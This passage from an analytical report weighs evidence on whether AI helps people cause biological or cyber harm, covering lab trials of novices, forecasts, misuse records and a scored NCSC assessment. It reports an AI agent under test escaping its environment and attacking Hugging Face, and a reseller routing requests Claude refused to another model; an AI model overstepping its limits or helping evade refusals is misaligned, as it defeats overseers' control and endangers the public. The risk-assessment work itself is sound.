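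In March 2025, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, judged that such tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins and other molecules, but that none could design an entirely new virus. The committee thought that the data needed to train such a tool did not yet exist. It also pointed out that a design is harmless until somebody makes it. Peppin and colleagues argued that these tools would probably improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI, because biological data are scarce and expensive.

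In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University posted a preprint on complete virus genomes they had designed with AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. The team tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses, some with genomes clearly different from any known in nature.

This contradicts the National Academies' judgement of six months earlier if "entirely new" means a working genome that nobody had seen before. It does not if the phrase means a virus unlike any natural one, because the team used a well-studied bacteriophage as a template and the designs were still recognisably related to it. The committee could reasonably defend this narrower reading, but an official who had read that AI could not design new viruses would probably have been surprised by the preprint.

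The result is more awkward for the committee because King and colleagues did not need a new generation of AI. They used two models called Evo, which the developers had released before the National Academies published their report, and trained them further on natural bacteriophages. A committee that reviews published results will tend to miss abilities that no one has tried to bring out, so when it concludes that existing tools cannot do something, it may only be that nobody has yet got them to do it. The 2024 studies likewise missed some of a model's knowledge when it refused to answer.

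The bacteriophages are much weaker evidence about weapons. Their genomes are very small, scientists have studied this group of viruses for decades, and an expert laboratory had to make and test every design. Evo's developers had also kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. That precaution may not last, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes research in which filtering the data did not stop people from adapting a model for potentially harmful purposes. The preprint contradicts a reassuring claim about design, but not the committee's point that making a virus is a separate obstacle from designing one.

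### What tests on paper and screen cannot show

To get from a test score to a risk, an assessor needs several other numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

A written test mainly helps estimate the chance of success, and only the part that depends on knowledge. It does not measure how many people would try, or whether they could get the materials and avoid the police. Anterola and colleagues used this formula to make illustrative estimates for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support any numerical threshold. If novices become five times as accurate on the Virology Capabilities Test, the yearly risk of an attack need not rise fivefold. It could barely change if equipment or hand skills are the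 main obstacle, or rise more than fivefold if several steps depend on the same knowledge, because the chances of success at each step multiply.

Written tests can also underestimate a model's help. Participants in the planning trials had hours or weeks and handed in one final answer. A real attacker might have months, and could show the model a failed experiment and ask what to try next. The critical failures that Anthropic's graders found would ruin a single attempt at a protocol. An attacker might discover some of them on the first attempt, while others might go unnoticed for months, and a count of the errors doesn't distinguish between the two.

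Poor results are reassuring only if the researchers tried hard to get the model's best performance. If well-trained people using a model that does not refuse requests still cannot write a workable plan, less capable people using the same model would probably struggle too. A good result supports only the conclusion that lack of knowledge would no longer stop someone. A test also stops being useful for tracking models once they pass it. Anthropic left out of its April 2026 assessment the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, because a higher score was no longer possible or no longer meaningful. Developers can write harder questions, but written questions cannot show whether a novice can keep cells alive for a month.

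## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far of how much AI helps beginners. It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques used in making viruses, including keeping human cells alive. About half of them could use AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported that the models made no significant difference to how many people finished the main tasks, although specialists and forecasters had expected a large one.

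### The Active Site trial

Active Site randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Four in five participants were undergraduates, about half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Each group had up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August.

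Participants got an equipped laboratory, a goal for each task and a stock list that included irrelevant items. They got no instructions beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, and they could not ask anyone for help. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard for success. The researchers lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

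Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that cannot reproduce by itself. Most of the success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
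| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main result. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with models. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate with only the internet, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

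Hong and colleagues had expected a much clearer result. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they had assumed.

The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. With groups of this size, the standard error of the measured gap between them is about 4.8 percentage points. The trial tested only for an improvement, at the 5% level, so the measured gap had to exceed about 1.645 standard errors, or 8 points, to count as significant. If the true gap were 6.6 points, that would happen about 39% of the time. Because so few people finished, the researchers used an exact test, which suits small numbers but is stricter, and this lowers the chance to about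 28%. The researchers calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which at such low success rates is nearly the same as a doubling of the rate.

The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, but the actual counts are somewhat better evidence. If models doubled the success rate, each of the nine people who finished had about a two-thirds chance of being in the model group, and exactly four of the nine would be in that group about 10% of the time. If models made no difference, this would happen about 25% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the trial, the doubling now has about a 29% chance. The same calculation gives 14% for a tripling and 3% for a fivefold increase, so the trial is reassuring about very large effects but much less so about moderate ones.

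### Signs of a smaller effect

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The estimates suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers designed this analysis after the trial, and it assumes the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be informative about another.

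The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where people with AI models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, and neither result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

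The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the other group at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a group with a few more people who get started will tend to lead at every step. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

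Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, as an attacker would. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask strangers for advice. These differences affect the success rates in both groups, but it is hard to say whether they make the models look more or less useful. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than someone with a strong motive, although participants got a bonus for staying to the end.

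The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and would presumably welcome a reassuring result. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and because the judging was blind, it is hard to see how they could have influenced the outcome.

### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of its results. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks.

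The forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 people in the model group would finish, but only four did. The trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably, but its result still contradicts this forecast, because four out of 77 implies a true success rate between about 2% and 13%. Forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI's scores on written tests, but in this trial they overestimated what people would do with its help.

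Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, followed by biosecurity experts. Virologists, who expected 30% and 40%, were furthest off. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, though the order held in over three quarters of the simulations that Parry and colleagues ran to test it.

The virologists' main error was to overestimate how often novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. They expected models to raise the success rate by about a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong and colleagues later estimated that the increase for the core tasks was also about a third. Ratios of median forecasts are only a rough guide to what individuals thought, but they suggest that the virologists may have had the best idea of how much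 the models would help.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

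The size of this revision was sensible, because the trial tested only one route to an outbreak, by one kind of person, while the estimate also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts. But the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the estimate may have fallen partly because they moved towards the group's view.

A different result in a later trial would also reverse the revision. The respondents gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. They thought such a result was unlikely soon. Their median forecasts were that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

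### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

Before the Active Site results came out, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported a much smaller trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The team asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

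Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

The result suggests that models help, but the sample is very small. If the model had no effect and four of the ten participants were going to finish on the first attempt anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the model group 26% of the time. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them.

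Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like this should not aim for statistical significance. They argued that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers learn more by watching how people use a model and where they go wrong. While preparing the study, for example, they had noticed that a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. They also recommended dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one.

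Their advice about segments is good, because in the Active Site trial only people who had succeeded in growing cells could go on to produce a virus, which left fewer people to learn from at that stage. Their case against statistical tests is weaker. Observation can show why a model helped one person and misled another, but an official deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the overall effect is, and a study of ten people cannot measure that. The two approaches work best together. In the Active Site trial, researchers could explain why the models helped so little only by looking closely at what participants had done.

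### Poor skill or poor advice?

Participants with models sent an average of 23 requests a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. During the trial, people with models lost confidence that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that models would have helped.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a video can convey better than text. Another is that participants did not know how to use the models well. Two in five never uploaded an image, for example, although the models could have commented on a photograph of an experiment. But Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they grew cells successfully, so simply using them more would probably not have been enough.

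The models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice has little chance of noticing such errors.

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation on the DNA task, the only one in which the model group had a lower success rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a set and a suitable method for combining them. This planning takes place entirely on a computer, so a good model should be able to help with it.

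In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group had requested materials and 56 of them had passed this step. Twelve went on to complete the task. The success rate for the hands-on work therefore seemed to be

12 / 56 = 21%

It looked as if nearly everyone had known what to do and most had lacked the skill to do it.

But many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong materials. The notebooks showed that, in their last attempts, 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination and another four had used an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had an approach that could have worked, so the success rate among those with a real chance was

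12 / 29 = 41%

The number of successes is still twelve, but the main obstacle now appears to be flawed plans. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were, and the other 17 had a workable one. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that mistakes by the models may partly explain why the trial found so little uplift.

The 41% is an upper estimate, as the researchers acknowledge. People who planned well may also have been more careful or better at lab work, in which case fewer than 41% of the other 31 would have succeeded even with a perfect plan. If those 31 had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. If the number who finished all three core tasks had risen in proportion, the model group's rate would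 have been about 11% instead of 5.2%. So better planning advice on this task might have turned a null result into a moderate benefit, but it would not have produced the 27% that forecasters expected.

The models' limits may also not fully explain the poor results. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models responded poorly to badly written requests, so an experienced biologist might have got better answers from them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes experiments in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which participants in the trial could also use, wrote instructions for a robot that then assembled DNA correctly. Researchers set up those experiments, so they don't show what a novice could have achieved, but they suggest that the model already had at least some of the necessary ability. Most of the internet group, who had to make the same choices without a model's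 advice, also failed. Bad advice explains why the models did not help more, but it doesn't show that participants would have done better without them.

This distinction matters for newer models because better answers would have changed little if most failures had come from poor manual skill. Advice can improve with each new release, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and respond better to poor requests. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the models' answers, and in 2025 forecasters who expected similarly good test scores to carry over into the laboratory were wrong. The reanalysis does make the forecast of only 7% for a 2026 trial look less secure, because the forecasters did not know how many people had failed at a step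 that better advice could fix.

The trial still supports the narrow, reassuring conclusion that models from mid-2025 did not greatly help novices with these tasks. It is now weaker evidence that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting against AI-assisted novices. The revision came mainly from correcting the mistaken assumption that anyone who requested the right materials also used them. That error matters more now that better models are available.

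### Tacit knowledge as a spectrum

Less than two weeks before the reanalysis, SecureBio had published a broader attack on relying on tacit knowledge for protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term for skills that have little in common. They arrange these skills along a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement:

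| Skill | Time a novice needs to learn it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which are easy to acquire because training material is plentiful and many procedures tolerate mistakes. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, including some still at school, take part each year in a competition to engineer biological systems.

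The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be harder, because biologists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five people in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks. An assessment that nobody could learn such techniques without years of training would have been wrong.

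But the same trial shows that learnable skills can still be a serious obstacle when a project needs all of them. Over half of the internet group could grow cells, yet only 7% finished the three core tasks. The number of biology graduates shows that many people already have basic skills, which is itself a concern, but not that someone without those skills could easily acquire them alone. Most graduates learned from teachers and colleagues over several years.

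The main question is whether the simplest route really needs so little judgement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's histories of weapons programmes suggest that even experienced teams ran into problems that nobody had written down. But most of those programmes aimed to produce large quantities of reliable weapons, and a lone attacker might settle for much less. The two views conflict less than the word "myth" implies, because they concern different threat models.

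Jia and colleagues distinguish knowledge that people could write down but usually don't from knowledge that resides in the body, such as a steady hand. A model can supply the first kind as soon as it learns it, but people still need practice to gain the second, which takes weeks rather than years for basic techniques. If models become good at diagnosing unfamiliar failures, they will replace the skills that take longest to learn. The written virology tests suggest that this is happening, but no laboratory trial has yet measured it in people working with a model from 2026.

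### Should trials test experts instead?

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If assessors wait until novices succeed in a trial, models may already have been helping more dangerous people for years. Past attackers, including Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, also tended to have training.

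*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar argument about people between the two extremes. It suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. An insider with legitimate access to a laboratory could be even more dangerous, because they can get around many of the checks that would stop an outsider.

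There is little direct evidence for this order. OpenAI's 2024 comparison of experts and students is inconclusive because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The Active Site trial found no sign that models gave more help to people with more biology experience, at least in growing cells, but this was a weak test because nearly all the participants were near the bottom of the experience scale. Nobody seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists.

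The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose there are a thousand people without relevant training for every specialist, and that both are equally likely to want to attack. Righetti estimates that 0.1% of the untrained and 20% of the specialists could make a virus. The would-be attackers would then include five capable novices for every capable specialist, so a model that doubled the novices' success rate would add far more capable attackers than one that doubled the specialists'. If specialists are the most likely to try, as Righetti assumes, the conclusion reverses. The dispute therefore depends mostly on who would want to attack, which laboratory trials can't settle.

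Assessors need trials of both novices and experts, because they test different threat models. A null result for novices provides very little reassurance about a team with laboratory experience, and the Active Site researchers do not claim otherwise. One of them writes in a post for METR (2026) that trials of expert teams are essential but will be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs stricter oversight. Experts also vary much more than novices do. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each biologist do one task with a model and a similar task without it, then comparing that person's two results.

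### Trials that cannot keep up

During the eight-week Active Site trial, AI companies released four new leading models. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, but participants had them for only the last part of the trial. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, companies had replaced most of the models participants had used.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 trial with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on that trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory, and describes the evidence on uplift there as mixed.

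The co-author writing for METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether assessors are still interpreting the cheaper benchmarks correctly. Labor is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of work, while its $1.9 million cost fell between the estimates for two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial turns out badly. A company can do this for a model it hosts, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

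A repeat of Active Site's trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as the original, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Researchers could instead give participants more time, so that more of them finish, or choose a main outcome that more people reach. Either change would make the result easier to interpret, but a task that most novices can complete may reveal less about the hardest parts of an attack.

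Automation may also change what a trial should measure. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People had built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when machines failed, and the demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells. The study did not measure how much such a system would help a novice. But someone who could use one would need less of the manual skill that Active Site's participants spent eight weeks trying to learn. Control over access to automated laboratories would therefore matter more.

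## What observed misuse shows

Tests and laboratory trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to. Real attacks also depend on motive, money, secrecy and luck, so a record of them would be the most direct check on a threat assessment. But an attack is recorded only if somebody notices it, makes it public and works out what part AI played.

### The public record in biology

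As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that AI made possible. The closest case is a plot in India. According to Inc., a US business magazine, authorities there arrested a doctor in 2025 who was planning to attack crowded parts of major cities with a plant toxin. *The Indian Express* reported that officials had recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history. The doctor had apparently used the chatbot, but no public account explains what it contributed. A doctor already has scientific training, and people were mailing a plant toxin to American politicians in 2013, years before chatbots could have helped them.

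ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Even this careful count omits the Indian plot, the most important case for biology, because India is outside those regions.

Much of the other evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could support weapons development. The scientists reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, in some cases through resellers. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and in one case it judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects,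 most of them ordinary civilian science.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody can determine from these cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. Scientists may have hidden their access because a state wanted to keep the work secret, or because they wanted the best tools for their careers. Since both explanations fit, the cases should not change a reader's estimate of the risk by much.

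OpenAI's evidence is even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that hundreds of users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and that some got detailed answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, as it was not legally required to do so. Mediafax's *WSJ* reports that people familiar with such requests to several companies' chatbots could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or just testing the chatbots. OpenAI later announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any concerned biology.

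### What a few quiet years exclude

Suppose attacks happen independently of each other, at an average rate of r per year. The probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a quiet record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three years without an attack therefore exclude only rates above about one attack a year, and hardly anybody has predicted that many. Lowering the bound to the 1.0% a year in Righetti's AI scenario would take 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to the 0.15% in the main estimate would take 2,000.

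In estimates for the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the yearly risk at 0.3% without AI that matches top virologists and 1.5% with it. Three quiet years also do little to show which rate is right. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 49% probability.

Even three years may be too long a period to count. The chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than today's, and Anthropic first said in May 2025 that it could not rule out its models giving novices serious help. Counting from then leaves about a year and a half, which gives a bound of about two attacks a year. An attacker might also need many months to prepare, so attacks using the latest models would barely have had time to appear in the record.

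Undetected attempts weaken the evidence further. If the authorities discover only a fraction d of attempts, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(nd). Three years without a known attempt would be compatible with up to two attempts a year if the authorities discover half of them, and up to ten a year if they discover a tenth. Aum Shinrikyo's release of bacteria in Tokyo went unrecognised for years. Police and intelligence agencies may also know of attempts that they have not made public.

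Companies' safeguards may also have reduced the amount of misuse on record, either by stopping attempts or by pushing people to places the companies can't see. In one of Anthropic's five cases, the operator of a reselling platform changed it so that any request Claude refused went to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not reveal which model this was or whether it answered.

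Counting people as well as years gives a more informative bound. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. If it had done so every year since 2002, those graduates would by now have accumulated about three million person-years. None of them is known to have carried out a deadly biological attack. The rule of three then puts the attack rate at no more than about one per million person-years, which is good evidence that very few trained biologists want to do this. But in Righetti's AI scenario, 981,000 people could make a virus. If they were as inclined to attack as the bound allows, there would be about one attack a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the absence of known attacks is not enough to show that.

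Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged in September 2026 that current chatbots had a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. The absence of attacks is consistent with Endy's view, but it is almost as consistent with a fivefold increase in a small risk.

### A cyber assessment with enough events to score

Cyberattacks happen every day, and many become known because the attackers demand a ransom. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which assessed how AI would affect cyberattacks over the next two years. The assessment is unusually easy to score because it uses the British government's probability yardstick, which gives each term a numerical range ("likely" means 55–75%). The table compares the assessment's main claims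 with later evidence, including the NCSC's May 2025 update, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

| Claim for the two years to January 2026 | Probability | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | In late 2024 the NCSC said criminals were using AI this way | Probably right |
| AI will produce more convincing messages to deceive victims | Highly likely (80–90%) | The update judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI to deceive people | Right |
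| AI will help attackers find valuable material in stolen data | Highly likely | The update listed processing stolen data among existing uses | Right |
| AI will make it harder to fix known flaws before attackers exploit them | Highly likely | By May 2025 attackers needed only days | Probably right, but AI's share is unknown |
| AI will contribute to the ransomware threat | Likely (55–75%) | In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal selling ransomware written with Claude | Right, but the size is unknown |
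| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Anthropic described a largely autonomous campaign only in November 2025 | Did not happen, as expected |
| Only attackers who are already capable will gain help with malware and with moving through networks | Highly likely | The ransomware seller seemed unable to write working malware without Claude | Wrong on a strict reading |
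| Some states have enough malware to train a model to evade security filters | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | States keep this secret | Cannot be scored |

The seven claims that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.14 when the middle of each range is used as the forecast. That is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But even with plenty of incidents, the score depends heavily on one debatable verdict. If the ransomware seller counts as a rare exception, the claim about capable attackers is right and the average falls to 0.04.

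The good score is also less impressive than it looks. Four of the verdicts depend on the NCSC's own later statements, including one from late 2024 in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn*. Most of the correct claims were predictions that an existing trend would continue, with no estimate of how large its effect would be. Such claims are hard to get wrong, and an official could not have used them to decide how much to spend on defence.

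The claims about what AI would not do were more informative but less accurate. In 2024 the NCSC said sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain restricted to attackers with expertise, resources and high-quality training data. The campaign Anthropic described in November 2025 came from a suspected state-sponsored group, which fits the prediction about resources. But the group used Claude, a commercial model, so it did not need its own training data.

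The NCSC had also predicted that AI would give novices no help in moving from one computer to others inside a network, and more skilled attackers only minimal help. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours with Claude's help. In another, a lone activist ran AI agents against political parties and media organisations. Most of these attacks came after the two years the forecast covered, so they do not count against it, but anyone still relying on it in mid-2026 would have been badly misinformed. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

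The assessment also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. Like the WMD Commission's "unless", this condition makes the forecast harder to refute, because its defenders could call any surprising advance a breakthrough. In 2025 the NCSC instead warned that "technical surprise is likely". It also changed its view of where AI would matter most, from deceiving people to finding and exploiting flaws in software. Better models probably prompted this change, and later misuse supported it. By 2026 a group that included two Chinese undergraduates was using Claude to search for unknown flaws around the clock, and the search produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

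The update also made the reassuring claim that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed before 2027. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the agent took more than 17,000 hostile actions, and OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI.

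The incident demonstrated the capability 14 months after the NCSC called it unlikely. The NCSC's defenders could argue that the incident does not count, because the NCSC was writing about attacks by people and nobody at OpenAI had ordered this one. Since "unlikely" means 25–35%, about three in ten events rated unlikely should happen, so one miss is weak evidence of poor judgement. The NCSC gave no probability in its next sentence, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", and the incident contradicts that claim more plainly.

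### How much did AI matter in the Binance theft?

An assessor testing a claim about uplift must also know what the attackers could have done without AI. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Public accounts of the theft are unusually detailed, but they don't establish this.

Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises Binance's preliminary report. In June an engineer installed a tampered version of a common software tool, which let the attackers learn who worked on the systems that held customers' money. In September they invited a different employee to fake job interviews and tricked him into running malicious code on a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. Nine days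 later they used stolen credentials to reach the system that authorised payments.

The FBI blamed North Korea, whose leader's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

Observers disagree about AI's part in the attack. Binance listed compromised AI tooling among the techniques the attackers combined. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes the attackers as exploiting a flaw in the AI tool. It also quotes Liam Salsi, a security specialist, who found it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large loss and stressed the need to keep assets separate. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, who runs a security company, considered the use of the victim's own AI tool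 new but said the other steps did not require a language model.

These views are compatible. An AI tool was part of the attackers' route, but whether they needed it depends on what else they could have done from the first employee's computer. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the headline is in Australian dollars) notes that Binance did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it. If they could have reached the other engineers by ordinary means, AI may have saved them only a few days. If the tool had access that nothing else on the computer had, the theft might have failed without it.

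An analyst counting "AI-enabled attacks" could reasonably include or exclude the theft. Because it was the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, that choice could determine the year's total losses. The theft should not affect the score of the NCSC's 2024 assessment, which explicitly excluded threats to AI tools, but it does support the 2025 update's judgment that the spread of AI systems almost certainly gave attackers more to exploit. The Indian plot is similarly hard to classify, because a ChatGPT history shows that someone asked for help but not whether they needed it, and far less information about the plot is public.

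### When waiting for incidents is a usable test

The more often a type of attack happens, the sooner a change in its rate shows up in incident counts. If investigators normally count 100 attacks of some kind a year, chance usually moves the total by about ten in either direction, so a doubling would be obvious within a year. If AI doubled the rate of an attack that happens once a century on average, most people would notice nothing, because the chance of 25 years without an attack would fall only from 78% to 61%.

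Even frequent incidents help test a threat assessment only if investigators can recognise them. A thief who takes billions of dollars cannot hide the loss, although the method may remain unclear. A failed attempt to grow a microbe may leave no trace outside one building, and a successful release could look like a natural outbreak. The dispute over the cause of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk lasted 13 years, even though the facility responsible was in the same city.

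The danger of waiting for clear evidence depends on how much harm each event does. Binance promised to cover its users' losses, and other companies can learn from what happened to it. Righetti's figures for the AI scenario imply an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The first clear evidence that a reassurance was wrong could therefore be an epidemic that kills more than a million people.

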